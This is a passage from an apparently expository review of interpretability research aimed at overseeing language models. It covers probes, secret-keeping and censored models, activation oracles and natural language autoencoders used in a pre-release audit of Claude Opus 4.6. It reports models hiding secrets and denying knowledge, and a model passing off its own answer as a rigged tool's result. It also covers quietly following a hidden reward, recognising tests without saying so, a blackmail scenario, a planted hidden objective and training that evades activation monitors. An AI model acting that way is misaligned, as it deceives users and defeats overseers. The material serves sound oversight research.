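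Even this baseline may be too lenient, because small errors in a roughly correct map can make wrong steps look right. Suppose the goal is due north and the agent steps west. The step will look right if the probe places the goal one column too far west, but not if it places the goal one column too far east. Random sideways errors of this kind would therefore make half of such steps look right, whatever the agent believed. The researchers could check for this by applying the probe's errors from one grid to another and counting how many wrong steps look right on the resulting maps.

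The decoded map also makes some correct moves look wrong. On the largest grids, about 13 in every 100 moves are wrong on the true grid but correct on the decoded one, and about 13 are correct on the true grid but wrong on the decoded one. On the smallest grids, the figures are roughly 1 and 9. If the agent acted on the decoded map, that map should predict its moves better than the true grid does, but for all five grid sizes it predicts them slightly worse or no better. The agent may well have a more accurate map than the probe can read, in which case some of the "explained" mistakes are coincidences between the agent's errors and the probe's.

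Arghal and colleagues think the problem lies in reducing a blurred map to single squares. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions each for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did. But if a move counts as right whenever it is right for at least one combination of positions, adding candidates can only raise the score. Three candidates for each give nine combinations. If each combination had an independent 25% chance of making a wrong move count as right, at least one would do so 92% of the time (1 − 0.75⁹ ≈ 0.92). Real candidates are often neighbours, so the true figure is lower, but the comparison still favours the decoded map. A fairer comparison would score the true grid in a similar way, by also accepting moves that are right for squares next to the real agent and goal.

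The study shows that the agent reaches its assigned goal from many starting arrangements, and that its activations contain the goal's approximate position. It has not yet shown that the agent's mistakes follow from its beliefs. Overseers would need that evidence to tell a confused agent from one pursuing a different goal.

### Whether stated preferences are stable

A grid has one goal, which the researchers wrote into the prompt. If training also gives models goals of their own, these should show up as preferences that stay the same when the prompt changes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and

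P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If two outcomes have averages one unit apart and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 92% of the time.

The fit improved as models grew larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like Thornley's apples, bananas and cherries. The preferences hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions, relabelled the options or put the questions after long software logs. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

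Forced choices can make preferences look more complete than they are. Models without a clear preference often picked "A" whichever outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options and treated a 50% result as indifference, which improved the fit. But a model with a preferential gap would also average 50%. Adding a dollar to one option, as in Thornley's example, could distinguish the two, because an indifferent model should then prefer that option.

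The preferences are also less stable when the task changes than when only the wording does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but rates of exchange, such as how many lives in one region equal one in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. When the models compared countries on qualities such as beauty or democracy, 37% of the comparisons between two contexts showed a significant shift. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama-3.1-8B the least, so greater capability did not bring greater stability here.

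A defender of stable preferences could reply that a model writing a Reddit post is predicting what such a post would contain rather than reporting its own preferences. The objection is fair, especially for the video script, where the model has to speak as the user. But a defender who makes it comes close to conceding that the model plays characters, and does not explain why the bare question, rather than the other prompts, should reveal the model's own values.

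Models' numerical judgements can also be inconsistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be equally happy with the first item or with the second plus $10. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function reproduced them. Because these judgements are about somebody else's preferences, they are only indirect evidence about the models' own.

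Even a perfectly consistent ranking of outcomes might not affect how hard a model works for them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first reproduced the earlier result in seven newer models, where the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks in an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. Other models judged the entries without being told the outcome. Entries written for outcomes in the top third of a model's ranking beat entries written for outcomes in the bottom third 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

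The models could do better work than they did with the ordinary prompt. When the prompt pleaded with them to try hard, their entries won 76.8% of comparisons with ordinary entries. Stated consequences also had some effect. Entries that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor. That may be a trained reaction to harmful content, since the researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose.

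Offering a preferred outcome did not improve the models' work compared with offering nothing. This counts against the explanation that they worked equally hard for different outcomes because most outcomes in the main test were good ones, such as saving lives in one country or another. Another possible explanation is that the models gave little weight to an imaginary sponsor. In earlier work cited by Zhou and Ackerman, preferences did predict a model's refusals and its advice about donations. The rankings seem to predict what a model will say when it has to judge between outcomes much better than how hard it will work to bring one about.

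## Tests of reading hidden knowledge when the answer is known

Arghal and colleagues used a probe to decode a map from a grid-walking agent. When the map disagreed with the agent's moves, they could not tell whether the agent or the probe was wrong. Researchers can avoid this doubt by testing reading methods on models with planted secrets or systematic errors, because they know the truth in advance and can score each method against it. Experiments on reading the latent knowledge of language models began in 2022, about a year after Christiano and colleagues published the diamond vault problem.

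### Looking for consistent answers

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's knowledge without any labels, since labels can pass on the mistakes of the people who write them. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and recorded the model's activations for both. They subtracted the average activations for each ending, so that the words "Yes" and "No" would not stand out, and trained a linear probe to estimate the probability that each statement is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ for the "No" statement, the probe minimises the average of

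[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. For "Are cats mammals?", the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

Across ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried putting wrongly answered questions before the real one, which can lead a model to continue the pattern. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence that the probe can be right when the output is wrong came mainly from UnifiedQA.

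The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because a probe with all its answers reversed has the same loss. Burns and colleagues scored both versions and reported the better one, although they suggest that statements joined by "and" could in principle identify which end means "true".

A more serious problem is that many properties besides truth are consistent. A probe can achieve a loss of exactly zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. It sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions that mention one, and does the reverse for all others. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the loss in this way, and reports experiments in which the method found the most prominent feature instead of the model's knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*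 (2024) attributes the failure to the method's assumption that truth will be the most prominent difference left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. What a person would say is also consistent, so nothing in the method prevents it from finding a human simulator.

### Models that err on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made the gap between knowledge and output much wider. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, models were trained to accept a sum in the "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high, so the expected answer to 21 + 34 = 65 was "true". Each of the 12 kinds of question had its own error, and training eight base models on each kind gave 96 test models.

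The researchers trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates an overseer who can check easy cases where the model is honest, but needs answers in hard cases where it isn't. In Alice's examples, the answer the model is about to give is also the correct one, so a probe could learn to track either, as with the two reporters in the vault.

Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one (guessing gives 0.5). On the hard questions, a probe that followed Bob's errors scored 0.53 and one trained on correct answers scored 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of that gap, for an AUROC of about 0.79. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than the training questions. Probes on later layers were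 less predictable.

The method of Burns and colleagues recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it used all the questions, including Bob's, which is its intended use. The objection to the method would predict this drop, since mixing the two characters gives the probe more features to find that are unrelated to truth.

Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector, which learned the normal pattern of probe readings across all layers from Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, without having seen any errors. This resembles the anomaly detection that ARC hoped to use on the vault, though some of the success may be due to Bob's name, which appears in none of the examples the detector learned from.

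I think these results are evidence against the worry that a probe trained on honest cases will always learn to predict the output. However, the errors came from lightly modifying models that already had the correct answers. A system that learned its errors along with everything else might not have a separate, readable representation of the truth.

### A word, a rule and a gender

The quirky models gave wrong answers, but they had no training in concealment. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. Both questioning the model and examining its activations revealed the word. In a larger study the same year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared many methods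 on three kinds of secret:

- **A word.** The model gives hints about "gold", "moon" or "flag", and the word never appears in its training data.
- **A rule.** The prompt contains an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, such as an instruction to reply in Polish. The model follows the instruction but never reveals it.
- **The user's gender.** The model answers every question as if the user were a woman, or as if the user were a man, but denies knowing which. Asked about iron intake, for example, it recommends 18 mg a day in one case and 8 mg in the other.

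The researchers tested whether the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that depended on those secrets. The models did about as well as unmodified models given the secret in their prompts.

They then asked a smaller language model, the auditor, to guess each secret from one conversation plus the output of one reading method. They told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. One internal method, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to activations from a middle layer, which gives the words the model would predict if that layer were its last. Another lists the words whose vectors are most similar to the activations. A third uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a few active "features" from a large learned set. The auditor sees each of these features as a short description or as related words.

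Instead of examining the model's internals, an auditor can choose inputs that create situations in which its training to withhold the secret applies less strongly. The table shows the results when a user had directly demanded the secret. Figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses. For the rule, the auditor made five guesses, and the figure shows how similar the best guess was to the real rule, out of 100.

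| What the auditor received | Word | Rule | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Conversation and logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Conversation and most similar words | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Conversation and feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Conversation and feature words | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Conversation and the most effective pressure | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

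Pressure worked best in all three cases, by a wide margin for the rule. The internal methods helped with the rule and the gender but hardly with the word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to name the word without using it, so its activations may contain no trace of the word. When the prompts asked for hints instead, the auditor succeeded 42.1% of the time with the conversation alone and about 85% of the time with the best internal methods. An overseer should therefore read a model's activations while the model is doing something that requires the knowledge, rather than while it is refusing to discuss it.

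A control supports the internal methods. When the researchers applied them to the unmodified base model, the auditor did no better than with the conversation alone, except for a small gain on the rule, which the base model could already partly decode. But no internal method was best for all three secrets, and the logit lens lowered the score for the rule on ordinary prompts from 23.7 to 18.5. Someone who didn't know what kind of secret to expect wouldn't know which method to trust.

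How researchers plant a secret also affects how easy it is to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models only on material related to their secrets. This left a bias towards the secret in the models' activations, which made the internal methods look unrealistically good at finding the word. In the final version, the training data contained ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related material. The models may still be too easy for the pressure methods, because they had only one round of training in keeping their secrets. Cywiński and colleagues concede that a longer conversation might have been enough to find the secrets.

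### Secrets that the testers did not plant

Chinese developers train their commercial models to censor politically sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models often refuse to answer questions about these topics or give false answers, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must hold at least some of the facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used these models to test methods for reading out hidden knowledge on concealment that no tester had designed.

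Two models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, answered 90 questions ten times each. Their answers were compared with more than 1,500 facts that came from an uncensored model and had been checked by another model. A fact counted as recovered if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. The smaller model's answers recovered 26% of the facts by default and 73% after extra training on honest answers about unrelated subjects. The data for this extra training contained none of the facts, so they must have come from the model itself.

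This training may not have taught the model to be honest. Training on ordinary chat data also made its answers more truthful, though less so, and filling the prompt with unrelated conversation helped too. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that some of the best methods seem to work by damaging the model's ability to hide information. Simple methods of this kind also worked on three much larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1.

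But the ranking of methods changed. The type of pressure that had worked best on all three planted secrets now drew less honest answers than plain questions did. Sparse autoencoders, which had been the best internal method for uncovering the user's gender, revealed little beyond the words already in the text, although Casademunt and colleagues don't rule out that they could work on other models. So a method's success on planted secrets is a poor guide to how well it will work on other secrets.

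The researchers also tested whether the models could identify their own false answers. When an answer was presented as another model's, the censored models judged it almost as accurately as the uncensored one did. But when asked directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, the smaller model answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

Probes did nearly as well as self-judgment in the smaller model and somewhat worse in the larger one, with much less computation. They were trained on pairs of identical statements unrelated to censorship, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. In each pair, one copy followed an instruction to be accurate and the other followed an instruction to be inaccurate. The probes' performance despite this unrelated training suggests that the models keep some general signal related to truth or deception even on topics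 they censor. The scores probably overstate how well all the detectors work, because the researchers left out answers that were partly true and partly false.

A drawback of using natural secrets as tests is that the researchers know the facts but not which of them the model knows. The 27% that the smaller model still didn't reveal may be hidden in the model or absent from it. But if a method fails to find a planted secret, the method is clearly at fault, at least when the model was using the secret at the time.

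### Asking another model about the activations

Most of these methods produce a number or a list of words that somebody must interpret. A verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in sentences, so an overseer can ask it questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers to answer any kind of question about activations, including questions very unlike those in their training.

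An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the activations enter at the placeholders. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder in an early layer, and v is the activation vector from the other model, the oracle continues its computation with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖,

where ‖·‖ is a vector's length. This adds v at a standard strength, whichever layer it came from.

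Training used about a million examples of three kinds. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive or a statement true. The other 64,000 were questions about instructions given to the model, such as what tone it was supposed to adopt. More data and more varied data both improved the results. Training took only about ten hours on one processor for a model with 8 billion weights. All the activations came from the original model, so the oracle was never trained on activations from a model with a secret.

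Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on the three kinds of secret from Cywiński and colleagues, using conversations in which a user demanded the secret and the model did not reveal it. The oracle named the hidden word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method and 1% for an auditor who saw only the conversation. It scored 59% on the rule, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method and 13% for the auditor. It also beat the earlier internal methods on gender. It matched or beat the best pressure method on the word and the gender, but scored far below the 97% achieved with pressure on the rule.

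These are good results for a single question with no adjustment for each secret. But the oracle names the right word only 21% of the time, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often guesses when it has little to go on, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. Its answers are better used as leads than as findings. The researchers also note that for some everyday problems, such as spotting invented facts, prompting the model works well without access to its activations.

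### Whose knowledge does the description convey?

Suppose a target model processes a sentence about the United States, and a verbalizer that receives the target's activations correctly outputs that the currency is the dollar. The activations may have encoded the dollar, or the verbalizer may have inferred from them that the text was about the United States and supplied the dollar from its own knowledge. In the second case, the overseer learns nothing about the target beyond the text it was processing, which the overseer already has.

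Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that this is a real possibility. Privileged information is information that can be read from the model's activations but not from its inputs and outputs. They tested two older methods: Patchscopes, which uses a copy of the model as the verbalizer without further training, and LIT, which trains the copy. On questions like the one about currency, LIT was right 64% of the time with the Llama model and Patchscopes 38%. A model given only the original text and the question was also right 64% of the time. With Ministral, the text alone gave 68%, more than either method.

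They also trained a network to rebuild the input text from the activations. A model that saw only the rebuilt text answered about as well as LIT on most of the tasks. So a verbalizer could succeed on such tests just by recovering the prompt from the activations.

To tell the explanations apart, Li and colleagues needed facts that were in neither the text nor the verbalizer's knowledge. They invented people with invented countries, foods and other attributes, trained only the target model on these people's biographies, and gave it prompts with the names but not the answers. A faithful verbalizer should be able to answer, while one that relies on the text or its own knowledge should fail. They then trained only the verbalizer on the biographies, in which case a faithful verbalizer should have nothing to report. The table gives the range of LIT's accuracy across six attributes.

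| Who had learned the facts | What a faithful verbalizer should do | How often LIT gave the invented fact |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | Answer correctly | 0% |
| Both | Answer correctly | 15–33% |
| Only the verbalizer | Fail to answer | 12–45% |

LIT gave the "right" answers when the target had none of the relevant knowledge, but never when only the target had it. I find the first row more damaging. The last row partly reflects guessing, because the verbalizer had learned at most ten possible answers for each attribute, so a random guess among them would be right at least 10% of the time. The middle row is also hard to interpret. A probe trained on the same activations reached only 18–38%, so the activations may have contained little about the invented people.

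The objection is weaker for Activation Oracles. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 invented people whose attributes could not be predicted from their names. Accuracy was about 5% for untrained verbalizers, about 14% for the open models' oracles, and 35% for an oracle trained on Claude Haiku 3.5. The hidden word also works as a control, because it did not appear in the conversation and was never used as a secret in the oracle's training. A reader of the text alone would find the word about 1% of the time, so the oracle's 21% accuracy must come mostly from the activations.

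A verbalizer can convey privileged information, but so far it conveys little of it. The open models that had learned about the 100 invented people correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about them. The oracles recovered only a small part of what the models would have said if asked. This comparison is somewhat harsh, since the models' knowledge was fragile, and their accuracy fell almost to chance when the same questions required a yes or no. But a verbalizer's failure to mention something is still very weak evidence that the model doesn't know it.

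An overseer of an ordinary model can't control which facts the target and the verbalizer have each learned. Li and colleagues suggest using questions on which the two would give different answers. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations, it is probably reading them. A plausible description is no evidence about the target if the verbalizer would have given the same one without the activations. This matters most for questions about goals, because a language model asked what another model is planning can always produce a plausible answer.

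### An oracle that stops seeing one word

Training an oracle on activations from the model that overseers suspect can make the oracle worse at revealing that model's secrets, even though such training is the obvious way to improve it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of one model to conceal "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book", and then trained an oracle on the activations of each version. They tested the oracles on models that gave hints and had trained only on the secret-word game. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

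The loss was mostly specific to one word. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model had trouble reading "leaf" but could still read "moon", even from a model that was hiding both. A probe on the oracle's own activations could still identify the missing word far more often than the 20% expected by chance, but the oracle's output steps ranked it low. The probability of the correct word recovered most when Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's additional training from a group of middle layers.

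A likely explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore concepts present in every training example, because they never help it answer any particular question. The experiments don't establish this. If it is correct, the blind spots will tend to cover traits that a model has all the time, such as a persistent aim. Other learned readers, including natural language autoencoders, could in principle have the same weakness.

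The study covers one model and five words. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse requests for the word, and their scores differed less. The 94% also depends on how strongly training imprinted the secret, as the earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues would suggest. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle found the word 21% of the time in a test where ordinary chat made up 90% of the secret-keeping models' training data.

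For now, it seems safer to train the oracle on a version of the model from before it could have acquired the secret. A company can do this if it modifies an existing model and keeps the original. It is much harder if the knowledge or aim arose in pre-training, because then there is no earlier version without it. Training can also teach a model to evade activation monitors, so tests on secret-keeping models without such training don't show how well a method for reading activations would work on models that have had it.

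## Reading the internal states of frontier models before release

A developer checking a new model before release has no planted secret to look for. It can't ask an Activation Oracle the right questions if it doesn't know what the model may be hiding, and it has no known answers to check the replies against. In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two methods of reading activations that don't need a question. Its researchers applied both to transcripts from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

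### Rebuilding an activation from its description

An autoencoder is a system that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. In a natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to read. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it in fewer than 500 tokens. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and outputs an activation. If h is the original activation, z the description and AR(z) the rebuilt activation, training reduces

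L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. Nobody has to know what any activation means, because the original serves as the answer key.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the score is 0.7.

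Training has two stages because a verbalizer that has never received a middle-layer activation as input writes nonsense. In the first stage, Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that stop at random points and summarises what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation at the stopping point, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage, the autoencoders explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. In the second stage, the verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖² for each description, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. The finished autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance, and the information they miss could matter to an auditor.

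The loss doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The warm start, together with a penalty that limits drift, seems to prevent this. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor must rely mostly on their ordinary meaning.

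But the warm start also affects how the descriptions sound. It trains the verbalizer on summaries of a model's imagined thoughts, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge introduces unknown biases. A description that reads like an inner monologue is therefore not evidence that the activation contains one.

A good score also doesn't show that a description conveys more than the model's input, an objection Li and colleagues raised against older verbalizers. The reconstructor starts out as the target model's own early layers, so it would rebuild the activation well if the description quoted the input. The verbalizers sometimes quote the text, but they can't copy all of it because the training passages are longer than the descriptions.

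### A tool result of 492

Automated tests during the audit showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one transcript, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result, which gave the user the false impression that the answer came from the code.

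The model might have misread the tool's output, noticed the mistake and quietly corrected it, or set out to mislead the user. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that stored answer. References to deception and an incorrect result appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy rather than that it planned to deceive.

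The researchers checked the verbalizer's account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature of a sparse autoencoder contributed to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. When the model produced its answer, it drew more strongly on this early result than on the tool's 492, though it used both. Attribution graphs don't involve the verbalizer, so the agreement between the two methods is good evidence about where the 491 came from.

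The graph is much weaker evidence about the model's motive, because it explains why the model reported the number it did, not why it left out the tool's result. In this transcript, the model was told that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, and was also told to report results accurately. It may have left out the 492 because it treated tool outputs as confidential. Running the same problem without the secrecy instruction would help show whether that was the reason or whether the model was trying to conceal the conflict between the tool's result and its own answer.

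### False details

The descriptions often contain false details. One description, for a prompt about a rhyming couplet, quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller model extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about general themes were right more often than specific claims. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records identified the subject but named a source that the passage didn't mention.

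Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the differences were too noisy to check individual claims. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction score rose, so a better score doesn't make any single claim more trustworthy.

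All these checks concern claims about the text, such as whether a passage mentions a certain chronicle. An auditor can't use them to find out whether the model suspected that somebody was grading it. Seeing the same claim repeated is also a limited safeguard, because neighbouring activations share much of their information and could lead the verbalizer to make the same mistake several times.

Editing a description gives a more direct test. In one experiment, the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results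 to the model's activations at a single token. This made the model give odd numbers much more often, and a random change had less effect.

The descriptions had therefore picked up something the model was using. However, the behaviour depended on the size of the reward in the formula, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

### Recognising a test without saying so

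Claude models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks staged. Auditors who rely on these remarks would miss any evaluation awareness that a model doesn't write down, and would then overestimate how natural its behaviour was.

To look for unspoken evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description at each one. A language model judged whether each description referred to a test or benchmark. They counted a transcript as evaluation-aware if any of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic judge 97% of the time.

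Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The method also flagged 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, and less than 1% of claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion that it was being tested.

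The researchers also checked 50 of the company's internal coding sessions and found two flagged transcripts, both about designing evaluations. They treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor. But with so few sessions, the true rate could be between about 0.5% and 14%, so the large sample of claude.ai conversations is a better comparison for the 16%.

These percentages depend heavily on how many tokens the researchers read. If each token had the same independent chance of being flagged, a test that flagged 26% of transcripts after reading 50 tokens from each would flag about 70% of them after reading 200 (1 − 0.74⁴ ≈ 0.70). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions.

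The method can also miss awareness of a test even when it is explicit in the transcript. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the model's words did. Part of the shortfall arose because the randomly chosen tokens often missed the short passage that mentioned a test. But even the tokens next to such passages produced descriptions with no sign of awareness, and nobody has explained why.

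These rates can't be checked against ground truth, because nobody can observe what the model represents about being tested except through methods like this one. The model's own statements can't serve as a check, since the purpose is to find what they leave out. Asking it afterwards whether the transcript came from a test is also unreliable, because the model could reread the whole transcript and work out an answer it had not reached while responding.

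Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead tested whether the rate moved in the expected direction. It was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the differences were within the noise. Adding a vector for "this is a test" to the model's activations raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

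The comparison with ordinary use and the rewritten prompts both change the input, so a verbalizer that only inferred the input would pass both tests. Changing the activations directly is a better test of whether the verbalizer reads the model's internal state. This worked even on multiple-choice exams where the model never mentioned being tested. It shows that the verbalizer detects a representation related to testing, which may not be the same as a belief by the model that it is being tested.

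A model can recognise the style of a benchmark without concluding that anyone is evaluating it, much as a teacher might recognise an exam question that a pupil has brought in for help. This difference matters for some of the flagged descriptions, such as "Consistent with swebench task format" and another that mentioned a question in the style of a known science exam. The descriptions from the blackmail scenario are more explicit, and one described it as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

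### Finding a planted objective

An auditing game comes closer to having a right answer. In 2025, Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams with different kinds of access to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a similar task to AI agents. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal this.

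The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the target and use various tools. It won if its report established that the target knew its biases were a documented phenomenon; noticing the chocolate was not enough. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions across the reply, and found the chocolate labelled as an example of a known reward-model bias.

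Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other tools for reading activations. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one win in ten would be 72% to 80%. An auditor who didn't already know the answer would still have to work out which of the ten reports was correct.

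The autoencoder was trained only on generic text, which didn't include the documents about the study. But its verbalizer began as a copy of the target, which had already learned the answer from those documents. When the verbalizer mentions the Oxford study, the information may come from the target's activations or from the verbalizer's inherited weights. Either source reveals something about the target, because the two models started with the same knowledge, but only the activations can reveal what information the target was using when it added the chocolate. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an unmodified Haiku would help distinguish the two sources.

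Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle can stop detecting what is present in all its training examples, which is another reason to worry about copying the suspect model. There is no sign of that problem in this case, because mentions of the planted objective generally increased as the autoencoder trained, apart from an unexplained spike halfway through.

The choice of layer made a large difference. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the network, which the researchers chose because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. Autoencoders that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. The main autoencoder for Opus 4.6 read a layer at that later depth. Auditors of a new model don't know at which layer an objective would show up, so they would need to read several, each with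 its own expensive autoencoder.

The autoencoder's advantage also depended on which data the agents could search. When they could search only the pre-training documents, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no further benefit. When the data also included later training, the agents tended to look in the wrong part, so the autoencoder helped. It helped by connecting odd behaviours the agents had already noticed, but it never significantly increased the number they found.

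### The Jacobian lens

An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, takes far less compute and needs no trained verbalizer. As described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), it calculates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

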